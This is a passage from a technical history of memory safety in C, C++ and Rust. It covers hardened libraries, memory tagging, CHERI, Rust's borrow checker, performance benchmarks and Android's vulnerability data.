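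Protections also failed to spread for reasons other than speed. Szekeres and colleagues blame incompatibility for the failure of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity, whose overheads they consider fairly low. Both techniques need to analyze the whole program, but real programs load libraries that were compiled separately, and a protected program may raise false alarms when it works with an unprotected library. Industry experts also considered any method impractical if programmers had to edit or annotate their source code, which ruled out Cyclone and CCured for large codebases regardless of their speed. Baggy bounds checking had neither problem, and its overhead on the Apache web server was only 8%, but it still found no wide use.

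Address randomization on Linux gives the clearest evidence that loss of speed affected adoption. On 32-bit machines, most distributions randomized the addresses of libraries, which didn't slow programs, but left the main program at a fixed address because making it movable slowed programs by 10% on average. Processors with 64-bit addresses can run movable code with little loss of speed, and the main distributions made movable programs the default on those processors within a few years of the survey. Concern about security may also have grown in those years, but the technique was the same and slowed programs less than before.

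Control-flow checks developed in a similar way. Twenty-one researchers list control-flow integrity and hardware-protected stacks among the industry's current best practices in an article on common standards, which Light Blue Touchpaper presented in 2025. Some of these checks were built into processors by then. In 2018, for example, Apple began building pointer authentication into its phone chips. The chip attaches a cryptographic signature to a stored address and checks the signature before using the address.

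### Bounds checks for 0.3%

The bounds checks that require the least extra work in C++ are in its standard library. Many C++ programmers store data in the library's ready-made containers, such as the vector, an array that can grow and that records its own length. The usual way of accessing an element did not check the position against that length, but a hardened version of the library does.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company introduced such a library in Chrome in 2022 and then on its servers, including those behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. The average overhead was 0.30%, so the hypothetical company with 10,000 servers would need about 30 more.

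Compilers can remove checks they can prove unnecessary, which explains some of the difference from baggy bounds checking's 60% overhead. The hardened library's overhead was 0.35% until Google's engineers found and removed one superfluous check. But the library checks much less than baggy bounds checking did, because it doesn't check arrays that a program reaches through bare pointers. It also doesn't prevent most use-after-free errors. Google attributes 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers used over about a decade to spatial errors, so even perfect bounds checks would have left a large share of those exploits possible.

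The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old, and fixing these cut one common type of crash on Google's servers by 30%. The checks also stopped Google staff who were playing the attackers in a security exercise. Google expects the checks to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year. Google reported all these results about its own work, and its code makes heavy use of the standard containers. A firm with older C++ full of bare pointers would gain less until it rewrote them.

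Adoption took work even with overhead this low. Google ran the checks in its tests for more than a year, fixing hundreds of bugs, then extended them to its servers over several months to avoid an outage. A few components remained exempt. Apple collaborated on the implementation (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025, *Practical Security in Production*). According to BSSw, a site about scientific software, Apple's developer tools now offer a hardened mode too, but C++ in this style is still not fully memory-safe.

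The C++ standards committee has since added library hardening to C++26. All three major implementations of the standard library already had some form of hardening, but each worked differently, so programmers couldn't rely on the same checks everywhere (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*).

If bounds checks slow programs down so little, part of the earlier resistance to them probably rested on misleading measurements. The slowdowns of 60% and more came from schemes that tried to protect every pointer in unmodified C programs. Those figures were a poor guide to the slowdown from checking only the arrays whose length the program already knew.

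### Memory tagging

In 2019 Arm, whose designs underlie most phone processors, published a specification for memory tagging. The program's memory allocator gives each block of memory a small number, its tag, and puts the same number in unused bits of the pointer to that block. The processor compares the two at every access. If neighbouring blocks have different tags, a write that runs from one into the next causes a mismatch, and the operating system can stop the program. The allocator changes a freed block's tag when it reuses the block, so an old pointer no longer matches. Unlike a hardened library, tagging can therefore catch use-after-free errors, and it also works for bare pointers.

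A tag has four bits and thus sixteen possible values. If an allocator chooses among them at random, an old pointer will match the new tag by accident once in sixteen times. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts gets through is

$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^n$$

which passes one half at the eleventh attempt. Each failure can crash the program and leave a record, so repeated guessing is risky for the attacker. A leak of the tags would make guessing unnecessary, and researchers showed that they could obtain tags on Google's Pixel phones by measuring how the processor behaves when it runs instructions ahead of time.

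Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a post of September 2025, explains why the company did not consider the first version of tagging good enough as a defence. The hardware did not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables. It also had a mode that reported errors late, which left an attacker a short time to act. Arm published a stronger version in 2022 after working with Apple, and the iPhone 17 applies it continuously to the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. (Google had offered tagging a year earlier to Android users who joined a programme for people at high risk.)

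Apple reduced the overhead by using tags only where needed. Its allocators already keep objects of different types on separate 16-kilobyte pages, which makes many attacks impractical without any tags. The tags protect smaller blocks that share a page with others of the same type. Even so, Apple gave up chip area, processor speed and memory for the feature and spent about five years developing it. In its post, Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal and gives no percentage.

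Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild real exploits from earlier years on the new system and failed every time, even after substituting other bugs for those that no longer worked. The system doesn't stop overflows within a single block of memory, though Apple considers usable ones extremely rare. Outside researchers have had less time with the system, and attackers who spend millions on an exploit will look for a way around it. Older phones lack the necessary hardware, and Wallach raises the same problem for all such schemes, asking what to do with the world's existing computers.

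Memory tagging spread differently from Rust or Java. Apple designs the processor, the operating system and the allocators, so it could decide alone to pay for the feature and switch it on for everyone who bought the phone, without customers having to ask. Developers of other apps have to opt in.

### Complete protection for existing code

CHERI, which researchers at Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, goes further by changing pointers themselves. In a CHERI processor, a pointer carries its bounds and a list of permissions along with the address, and the hardware checks them at every access. A hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears it if a program tampers with the contents. These pointers resemble CCured's, but the hardware does the checking and doesn't depend on a secret that could leak. Programmers can recompile most C code for CHERI with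 limited changes.

The 21 researchers, some of whom developed CHERI, class it as strong memory safety alongside languages like Rust. They report that several companies are trying a small Microsoft processor based on CHERI. They suggest a timeline in which nearly all new security-critical systems use some form of strong memory safety by 2037, and ordinary new products do so only in the decade after that. CHERI needs new chips, and chip makers have little reason to produce them until software exists to use them.

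CHERI's guarantees also depend on the hardware working correctly. Schreyer simulated attacks that physically disturb a CHERI processor and found that one or two precisely aimed faults could defeat its protection. CHERI's designers exclude such attacks from the threats it is meant to stop. These attacks are a concern mainly for devices that an attacker can physically access.

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, is designed to provide complete memory safety on ordinary processors. It attaches bounds to every pointer and uses a garbage collector for freed memory. Programmers can leave most source code unchanged but have to recompile every library the program uses, and many programs slow down by far more than 10%. Fil-C suits the many old C programs that would still run fast enough.

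Several partial protections can also be combined. Laramore and colleagues tested this with Checked C, a Microsoft extension of C that adds bounds to pointers, together with a software form of memory tagging and two allocators that prevent the dangerous reuse of freed memory. The best combinations covered five of six categories of memory error, and those five account for 99.8% of the reported vulnerabilities in the types of flaw they examined. But the protected C programs took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long as Rust programs doing the same tasks. Combining Checked C with software tagging caused immediate crashes because the two handled memory in conflicting ways.

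One of the allocators slows programs by only 2.3% when used alone, although it uses 61% more memory. It would pass the 10% test of 2013, but an engineer who wants full coverage has to use the whole combination, and the overheads add up.

### The dispute over safe subsets of C++

Another way to keep existing code is to make part of C++ itself safe. Adobe's *Memory safety and C++ successors* discusses two approaches. The first uses "profiles", sets of rules that a programmer can switch on for a source file so that the compiler forbids or checks certain risky constructions. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, favours this approach, and Herb Sutter has proposed rules for detecting pointers that outlive their objects. The second comes from Sean Baxter, who added rules modelled on Rust's to his own C++ compiler, Circle.

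Profiles would be much easier to adopt, because most existing code could stay as it is. Adobe doubted that they would be enough to make C++ memory-safe, and thought the standards committee was reluctant to prioritize the problem. It worried that Circle was maintained by a single developer who had not published the source code. In 2024 Baxter submitted his design to the committee under the name Safe C++. Committee members preferred profiles, but did not have them ready in time for C++26 either.

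The technical disagreement is about how much a compiler can infer from the code. To rule out use-after-free errors, it must determine how long each object exists and which pointers may refer to it. Supporters of profiles think sensible default rules and a few annotations will catch most errors in ordinary C++. Baxter argues that C++ code doesn't contain enough information for a guarantee, so programmers have to add it, much as they do in Rust. If he is right, a firm that wants the guarantee will have to rewrite a great deal of code even if it stays with C++, and will lose much of the saving from not switching languages.

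Google takes a similar view in its white paper and expects high assurance only from languages with rigorous guarantees. The 21 researchers, by contrast, count memory-safe subsets of C++ among the strong technologies. The subset they cite, Safe Buffers, requires bounds checks on every buffer access, which addresses spatial errors but not temporal ones.

### Did partial protection help or delay the full remedy?

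The 21 researchers write that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities has been roughly constant for over two decades, despite auditing, fuzzing and other efforts. They see the later defences as merely continuing an arms race with attackers. This could suggest that the industry's measures in those years achieved little.

But code can become safer even if the rate of memory vulnerabilities stays constant. They also say that memory bugs have consistently made up about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities, but that share can stay the same while the total falls, provided that other bugs become rarer too. If a company's C++ code grows from 10 million to 40 million lines while researchers report 200 memory vulnerabilities every year, vulnerability density falls from 20 to 5 per million lines. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for them.

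Memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), so the claim is wrong if it is meant to cover every large codebase. Android does support a narrower version, that testing and patching alone did not bring the numbers down. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes a "stubbornly high plateau" that ended once programmers wrote new code in safe languages. The decline was steeper than Google's simulation had predicted, and the company thinks its parallel work on the unsafe code may be the reason, so the partial measures may also have helped.

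Canaries, randomization and tagging leave bugs in place but make them harder to exploit, so the harm attackers cause would be a better measure of these protections than the number of vulnerabilities. The evidence on harm is mixed. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, including to British hospitals, through a memory flaw in Windows. Google (2024) reports that attackers exploited a nearly record number of vulnerabilities in 2023, and estimates that memory bugs made up 75% of those they used before a fix existed. But Apple says that the only system-level attacks it has seen on iPhones come from spyware that costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. Apple has an interest in saying so, and its control over which apps people can install may also help explain why it sees so few attacks. Still, if an attack that a student could once write now takes a well-funded team,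 most users are safer even though the bugs remain.

Partial protection plausibly weakened demand for safe languages, but this is hard to prove. As the 21 researchers point out, a software maker that used canaries and randomization could truthfully tell customers that it followed industry best practice, and so it had less reason to do more. Each new protection also made it easier to put off a rewrite. But until about 2015, kernel and browser developers had almost no safe language they were willing to use, so for much of this period there was little demand for these protections to weaken.

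The companies that later did most to adopt safe languages had also invested heavily in protecting C and C++. Apple created Swift and worked on memory tagging for five years, while Google moved Android's new code to safe languages and hardened its C++ library. This suggests that partial protection doesn't make firms complacent, since otherwise these two would have been among the last to adopt safe languages. But they may be exceptions, because they have large security teams and see many attacks. A smaller firm that only switches on the compiler's default protections might well stop there.

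## 2006 to 2019: how Rust removed most of the running cost

Rust, the safe language that browser and kernel developers eventually accepted, began as one programmer's hobby. In 2006 Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, found the lift in his apartment building out of order because its software had crashed. GitHub's *Why Rust is the most admired language among developers* (2023) gives this as the inspiration for Rust. Hoare worked on the language alone until 2009. In *10 Years of Stable Rust* (2025), he recalls that his first compiler did almost no type checking and produced very slow programs for a single kind of processor.

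In 2009 Mozilla began paying a team to work on Rust. From 2012 it also paid for Servo, an experimental browser engine written in Rust, which tested the language on real work. Dozens of engineers worked on the two projects for about a decade. *Boiling the Ocean, Incrementally* (2017), a Firefox engineer's account, describes the plan as building a replacement for C++ and then using it to replace Firefox's engine. Hoare calls the investment very unusual and very improbable. Anyone could use Rust for free, including Mozilla's richer competitors, so Mozilla could keep only a small part of the benefit. By 2020, when Rust needed more sources of money, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others were hiring its key developers.

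Early versions of Rust had a garbage collector for some kinds of data and a runtime, a layer of supporting code that ran with every program. The team removed both. By the time of Rust Blog's *Road to Rust 1.0* (2014), a programmer could write an operating system kernel in Rust. The team also used LLVM, the software behind Apple's C++ compiler, instead of writing its own optimizer, so Rust programs benefited from years of work on making C++ fast.

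Rust 1.0 came out on 15 May 2015. Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.0* (2015) promised that later versions would, with minor exceptions, still compile existing code. Until then, the language had changed so often that programs written in it were hard to maintain, and a firm that expected to keep its code for twenty years could hardly have used it.

### How the compiler prevents a use-after-free

In Rust, every value has one owner, which is normally a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory. The compiler can work out in advance where this happens, so the program needs no garbage collector. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, Rust's checked form of a pointer, but a reference must never outlive the owner. The compiler rejects this fragment:

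```rust
let document = String::from("Dear Sir");
let line = &document;
drop(document);
println!("{}", line);
```

The first line stores a text in memory and makes `document` its owner. In the second, `line` borrows the text. The third passes ownership of the text to `drop`, which frees the memory, and the fourth tries to print the text through `line`. This is the use-after-free described at the start of this history, and a C compiler may accept the equivalent program.

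The Rust compiler works out the reference's lifetime, the part of the program in which the reference has to stay valid. Here the lifetime extends to the fourth line, so the compiler reports an error at the third. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program is correct and compiles. Rust 1.0 would have rejected the swapped version too, because its compiler treated such a borrow as lasting until the end of the surrounding block. Developers later redesigned the compiler to track borrows more precisely, so programmers spent less time rearranging code that was already correct.

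Rust also allows a value to have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it at any one time. Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first element of an array while adding more elements. When the array outgrows its space, the library moves it and frees the old memory, but the reference still points there. Rust rejects this program because adding an element changes the array while another reference to it is still in use. The same rule prevents two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, from changing the same data without coordination.

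Some data structures don't fit these rules. In a network of friends, for example, many people's records may point to the same record, which then has no obvious single owner. For such cases, Rust provides pointers that count how many references exist, and others that check the borrowing rule at run time. Both make the program do some extra work.

### Array bounds and unsafe Rust

The compiler often cannot determine an array's length or the index a program will use, so Rust checks most array accesses at run time. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019) gives an example from Firefox's old C++ code. A function used a position from one array to look up an element in a second array, and could read past the second array's end. A literal translation into Rust would compile, but the program would stop in a controlled way when the index was out of range. Programmers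 can avoid many of these checks by using an iterator, which goes through the elements in order without an index.

Systems programmers also need to do things the compiler can't verify, such as writing to an address reserved for a hardware device. They put such code in a section marked `unsafe`. *MISRust* (Molz, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists five operations that Rust permits only there: following a raw pointer, calling a function marked as unsafe, using a global variable that can change, reading a field of a union, and implementing an interface whose promises the compiler can't check. The borrowing rules for ordinary references still apply there.

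A mistake in unsafe code can cause a failure elsewhere. *LITERSAN* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program saves a raw pointer to a login token. The program frees the token's memory when its owner goes out of scope, but later turns the saved pointer back into an ordinary one and reads the freed memory through it. To rule this out, a reviewer has to examine the unsafe line and every place that could affect the pointer.

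Unsafe Rust made the language easier to adopt because people could write real programs before Rust had a safe way to do everything they needed. It also answers part of Stephen Kell's argument that C lasted because its programs can work with memory laid out by other software or a device. Rust programs can do that too, and programmers can put the unsafe code behind a safe interface.

### Rust's speed compared with C

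Measurements of Rust's speed differ widely, partly because they compare different things. *Towards Understanding the Runtime Performance of Rust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared Rust and C versions of 22 textbook algorithms, written with the same structure and averaging about 50 lines. The Rust versions took 1.96 times as long on average. But the researchers had switched on checks for integer overflow, which Rust normally leaves out of finished programs. Without those checks, the Rust versions took 1.77 times as long, and without bounds checks as well, they took 1.27 times as long.

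Requiring both versions to have the same structure makes the languages easier to compare, but it puts Rust at a disadvantage because the programs step through arrays by index, as C programs do. The researchers also compared ten programs that volunteers had tuned for speed in each language. The Rust versions of these took 1.35 times as long as the C versions, even with overflow checks on, though the Rust programmers had often used unsafe code to avoid checks.

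*Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* examines the causes more closely. It reports tests of twelve benchmarks on two processors, repeated with a modified Rust compiler that left out the bounds checks. The table shows some of the results from the Intel processor, with C's running time set to 1.

| Task | Rust | Rust without bounds checks |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, by index | 1.71 | 1.40 |
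| Matrix multiplication, with iterators | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Selection sort | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| PageRank (ranking the nodes of a network) | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Binary search | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Quicksort | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Reading a large table of text | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Decoding text characters | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In eight of the twelve benchmarks, at least one Rust version was faster than C or within 10% of it. Some benchmarks had several Rust versions, and a programmer who didn't pick the fastest would do worse. Quicksort makes many checks but loses little time, because the processor predicts that each check will succeed and continues without waiting for the result. Selection sort took nearly three times as long as in C on the other processor, an AMD model, because a redundant check inside its main loop kept the compiler from applying a standard optimization. The researchers changed the compiler to make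 the check once before the loop, which removed the whole slowdown and kept the program safe. Part of Rust's remaining slowdown therefore comes from compilers that could be improved.

Rust tends to perform better on larger or more ordinary programs than on Zhang and colleagues' algorithms. Ivanov's *Is Rust C++-fast?* (2022) compared everyday routines and found only a minor disadvantage for Rust. In *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019), a Rust driver achieved more than 90% of the C version's performance when processor time was scarce, and bounds checks accounted for most of the loss. In the user study *Translating C To Rust* (2024), participants translated C programs without being asked to make them fast. Of the eight translations closest to the originals, five ran faster than C and one ran about 40% slower.

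The gap between Rust and garbage-collected languages is much larger. *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2024) reproduces measurements of 27 languages in which Java programs took about 1.8 times as long as Rust programs and used 1.9 times as much energy. Rust also needs no spare memory for a garbage collector, though it can waste memory in other ways. In *The Story of Stylo*, a 2017 talk about Firefox, Matthews showed how the Rust compiler of the time could use 16 bytes for a small piece of data that a programmer could fit into 8 with a clumsier design.

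The 2013 survey of defences for C put the limit for wide adoption at a slowdown of roughly 10%. Much Rust code meets that limit and some doesn't, but the limit matters less for Rust than it did for a scheme that slowed every use of a pointer, because a Rust programmer can fix a slow loop by rewriting it with iterators or, as a last resort, using unsafe code to skip the checks there. Nobody has measured the difference in speed for a whole product by having comparable teams write the same browser or kernel with equal care, once in Rust and once in C or C++.

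### Firefox's style engine

Rust had its first large test in November 2017, when Mozilla replaced Firefox's style engine, which works out the font, colour and spacing of everything on a page. The old engine had about 160,000 lines of C++, and the new one, Stylo, had about 85,000 lines of Rust, according to *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (Goregaokar, 2017).

Mozilla wanted to style web pages faster by having several processor cores work on different parts of a page at once. This is possible because the style of a paragraph depends on the section that contains it but not on the paragraph next to it. Mozilla had tried this twice in C++ and abandoned both attempts. Goregaokar, who worked on Rust and Servo, blames the failures on bugs in which threads interfered with each other's data. Such bugs depend on timing, so they are hard to notice and even harder to trace.

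Neighbouring elements often share font data, for example. If one thread changed a heading's font while another was reading the shared data, the second might use a mixture of old and new values. In Stylo, a thread that wants to change the font must first make its own copy, unless nothing else is using the data. A C++ programmer could follow the same rule, but the Rust compiler rejects code that breaks it.

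Stylo still had to call old C++ code from several threads, so the two languages could be compared within one project. Goregaokar reports that interference bugs kept appearing in the C++ code but were basically never a problem in the Rust code. Matthews's team used an analysis tool to follow every path from Stylo into the C++ code and found more than 30 existing hazards. This comparison is better evidence for Rust than the two failed attempts, because the same engineers were working on the same browser at the same time.

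Amazon's home page loaded 30% faster. Mozilla's *Inside a super fast CSS engine* (2017) claimed that the engine could run up to 18 times faster on a machine with enough cores. Rust wasn't the only reason for the speedup, because the Servo team had redesigned the engine from scratch and borrowed ideas from four browsers. Mozilla also employed many of the people who had created Rust and wanted it to succeed. A third attempt in C++ with the same design and staff might have worked, although Goregaokar doubts it.

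Mozilla, like the companies that had adopted Java, got memory safety along with something it wanted more. It called the improved security a "happy byproduct" and measured it afterwards. The style code had accumulated 69 security bugs since 2002, and Mozilla judged that 51 of them (74%) could not have occurred in Rust.

### Where the 70% figures come from

Microsoft and the Chromium project soon published similar shares for much larger bodies of code. These are the figures of about 70% cited at the start of this history. In 2019 Microsoft reported on the vulnerabilities it had fixed through security updates over more than a decade, which its engineers had sorted by year and cause. The count covered vulnerabilities of every severity in Microsoft's products generally.

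In 2020, Chromium's engineers did a narrower count, examining 912 security bugs rated high or critical that had affected the released version of the browser since 2015. About half of the memory bugs among them were use-after-free errors.

The two figures agree less than they seem to, because counting only severe bugs usually raises the share of memory bugs. In Mozilla's style engine, for example, memory bugs and related errors made up about three quarters of all security bugs, but 32 of the 34 that Mozilla rated high or critical. Security engineers give high ratings to bugs that might let attackers run their own code, as memory bugs often do. Mozilla describes these ratings as educated guesses about how easily an attacker could exploit a bug.

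Both counts also include only bugs that someone found. Fuzzing is good at finding memory bugs because they tend to crash the program, whereas a forgotten permission check doesn't. Memory bugs may therefore make up a smaller share of all bugs than of the counted ones. The counts don't measure harm either, since attackers also use stolen passwords and fraudulent emails, which don't depend on bugs in C++.

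People have often applied the figure too broadly. Xia and colleagues, for instance, write that memory bugs account for 70% to 80% of all software vulnerabilities, though neither Microsoft nor Chromium counted all software. The original figures were still relevant to a company with millions of lines of C++, because even after years of fuzzing, training and partial protection, most of the serious flaws that Chromium's engineers found were of a kind that safe Rust rules out.

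### The costs that remained

A firm that wanted to use Rust first had to train its programmers. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 83% of developers found Rust difficult and 42% worried about how long they would take to become productive. These figures measure opinions, but Google later collected data on productivity in Android. Goregaokar reports that Firefox developers enjoyed learning Rust, and that many found its ownership rules close to how they already thought about memory. But they had worked on a large C++ program for years, and a programmer who had used only Python would have had more to learn.

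Compiling was slow. Matthews reported that the largest Rust package in the build had about 300,000 lines. On a 2015 laptop, Matthews measured 6 minutes 35 seconds for an optimized build and a minute and a half for a build meant for testing. Programmers wait every time they rebuild the program, so this is not a switching cost. But customers never notice the delay, and it doesn't grow with the number of servers or users.

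The shortage of libraries was temporary. Rust had about 2,000 shared packages in 2015 and more than 180,000 in 2025, according to Hoare. At version 1.0 it also lacked good editing tools and a standard way to handle many network connections at once. Early adopters had to build some of this themselves, and later adopters could use it for free, so every firm had a reason to let others go first.

Connecting Rust to existing C and C++ code caused more lasting trouble. For each Rust function that Firefox's C++ code called, Stylo's developers had to write a matching C declaration and update it by hand whenever the Rust function changed. The two languages could exchange data through function calls, which allowed checks but took time, or Rust could read C++ data directly, which was faster but bypassed the checks. The developers also had to modify parts of Rust's standard library, which stopped the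 program when memory ran out. Firefox needed to recover when memory ran out, since a substantial proportion of its users had versions that could address only a limited amount of it.

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices face an additional cost. Safety standards in these industries require coding guidelines, and no complete set exists for Rust. Molz and colleagues examined MISRA C++ 2023, a widely used set of 179 rules for C++, and found that 57 don't apply to Rust and 11 need rewording. Code written only in safe Rust automatically satisfies 89 of the other 111, but 36 of those have to be enforced again in unsafe code. One of the rules that need rewording requires programs to conform to the international standard for C++, and Rust has no such standard. Suppliers have begun to offer Rust compilers qualified for use in cars, so the obstacle is shrinking, but a carmaker with an approved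 C++ process would have to pay for approval again.

Rewriting old code was usually the largest cost, and it carried risks. While replacing Firefox's style engine, Mozilla's engineers accidentally reintroduced a serious bug that let websites find out which pages a user had visited. The C++ version contained a check to prevent this, which the engineers overlooked. Automated tests should have caught the mistake, but the engineers had temporarily switched off the relevant mechanism to make the tests run faster. A memory-safe language doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

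For systems programmers, Rust had changed most of the cost of memory safety from a permanent running cost to a switching cost, so the case for adopting it now depended heavily on whether the code had already been written. Suppose six engineers need two years to rewrite an old component whose memory bugs occupy one engineer for half of each year. The rewrite takes twelve engineer-years and saves half an engineer-year annually, so the firm needs 24 years to recover the time, if it ignores the damage that break-ins do to its customers. Now suppose the firm needs a new component of the same size, which would take twelve engineer-years in C++. If Rust adds one engineer-year for training and links to old code, the firm recovers the extra time in two years. A garbage-collected language would have made new systems code slower or increased its memory use for as long as it was in service, but a firm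 could now write its next component in Rust and leave the old ones in C++.

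## 2019 to 2026: what happened in Android, Linux and other large codebases that adopted Rust

Google's Android team has followed this policy for an entire operating system. From about 2019 it moved new development to memory-safe languages, because memory bugs in C and C++ were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Android programmers write much of the system in Java and Kotlin, a newer garbage-collected language, and use Rust for work that would otherwise need C or C++. They leave most of the old code alone except to fix bugs. The team works on tools that let Rust and C++ code call each other safely, and in 2024 Google gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars to help with this. Android is the best-measured case, and security agencies have cited it as proof that other software makers could switch.

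### Why Android can leave most of its old code alone

The policy seems to leave most of the danger in place, since most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. But most vulnerabilities are in code that programmers wrote or changed recently. A vulnerability lasts only until somebody finds and fixes it, so code that people have used, tested and attacked for years has fewer left than new code. Google describes the decline as exponential. If new code has a vulnerability density of $D_0$, and a vulnerability survives for $\lambda$ years on average, then code that nobody has changed for $t$ years has a density of

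$$D(t) = D_0\,e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Vulnerability density halves every $\lambda \ln 2$ years, where $\lambda$ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability in years. In Android and Chromium, new code has 7.4 times the vulnerability density of five-year-old code, which corresponds to an average lifetime of 2.5 years and a half-life of about 1.7 years. Google also cites a wider study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), whose lifetimes give a ratio of 3.4 and a half-life of about 2.8 years.

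Suppose a firm's programmers write enough C++ to add 100 memory vulnerabilities a year, and that the half-life is 1.7 years, which means a vulnerability goes undiscovered for about 2.5 years on average. The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities will settle at about 250, because people then find 250 / 2.5 = 100 a year, as many as the programmers add. The table shows what happens to those 250 if the firm carries on, or starts writing half or all of its new code in Rust. The figures are based on the assumption that Rust code has no memory bugs.

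| Years after the change | All new code in C++ | Half in Rust | All in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 250 | 181 | 112 |
| 5 | 250 | 142 | 34 |
| 10 | 250 | 127 | 5 |

In the last column, the firm has 98% fewer memory vulnerabilities after ten years without rewriting any old code. With the longer half-life, 29% would remain after five years instead of 14%. If a firm switches only half of its new code to a memory-safe language, the number of vulnerabilities levels off at half the original.

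Google simulated a gradual switch to memory-safe languages, in which the codebase doubles every six years and programmers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. The amount of unsafe code still grew, but the number of memory vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end because a growing share of the unsafe code was old.

The formula also shows why rewriting existing code is usually a poor use of programmers' time. Replacing five-year-old C++ with Rust removes about a seventh as many vulnerabilities as writing the same amount of new code in Rust instead of C++ would prevent, and the rewrite adds no features.

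This reasoning has a weakness, because researchers can only measure the lifetime of vulnerabilities that somebody found. The figures leave out bugs in code that nobody has examined closely, so old code may look safer than it is because people have stopped searching it. Something like this happened in Linux in 2026, when people began using AI tools to search the whole kernel for bugs. The number of vulnerabilities that developers fixed per release rose from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). Many were minor flaws in obscure drivers, some of them for hardware that hardly anyone still owns, and maintainers also had to deal with reports of bugs that didn't exist. Still, the old code held far more bugs than earlier counts suggested. A firm with a lot of old C++ could remove vulnerabilities faster than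 the formula predicts if its own engineers use these tools first, but attackers can run the same tools.

### Did Android's memory bugs really become rarer?

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, then below 20% for the first time in 2025. These are Google's figures about its own product. When Google published earlier figures, Malwarebytes advised readers in *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) to ask who had compiled the numbers, what they had counted and how they had separated the categories.

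The fall in the share of memory bugs was exaggerated by an increase in other bugs. Dark Reading reports 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024. If these were 76% and 24% of all Android vulnerabilities, there were about 70 of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. Had the other kinds stayed at 70, memory bugs would have made up 34% of the total in 2024 instead of 24%. But the number of memory bugs itself fell by 84%, so most of the improvement was real. The increase in other reports also makes it unlikely that researchers had simply lost interest in Android.

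The number of memory vulnerabilities rose slightly in 2023, interrupting the decline. Google attributes the rise to an unusually large number of reports of every kind that year.

It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to safe languages, because Google was also working to make its C and C++ code safer in those years, and there was no parallel version of Android without Rust for comparison. The timing supports Google's explanation, since the share of memory bugs has followed the share of new code in unsafe languages fairly closely.

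### One near-miss in five million lines

By November 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google knew of one memory-safety vulnerability in that code. Google fixed the bug, a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, before any public release. Attackers couldn't have used it anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with areas the program can't access, so an overflow crashes the program instead of changing other data. That is 0.2 known vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, while Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at close to 1,000 per million.

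One case is a tiny sample, but the gap between Rust and C and C++ remains large even after allowing for chance. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, finding one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, by the usual 95% standard. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The comparison has bigger problems. The Rust code is young, so some of its bugs probably haven't been found yet. The C and C++ figure is historical, and much of that code predates Google's current tests and its hardened library. A fairer comparison would be with C++ that the same engineers write today, but Vander Stoep gives no density for that. Programmers may also have used Rust for different kinds of component. If, for example, people have found only a tenth of the memory vulnerabilities in the Rust code, and modern C++ has a tenth of the historical density,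 the figures become 2 and 100 per million lines. Rust's density is then lower by a factor of 50 instead of several thousand. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but the errors would have to be much larger than these to eliminate Rust's advantage.

The same data count against critics' suspicion that unsafe Rust is at least as dangerous as C. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those lines had been as buggy as the historical C and C++ code, they would have contained about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but they contain far fewer. Vander Stoep isn't sure why. He suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe sections, that programmers keep these sections small and behind safe interfaces, and that reviewers look at them more carefully.

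### Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks

Google adopted Rust for security and then found that it also saved time. At Google, other engineers review each code change, and the author revises it until they approve it. If an approved change causes trouble, the team rolls it back (withdraws it in a hurry), which can hold up several teams at once. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

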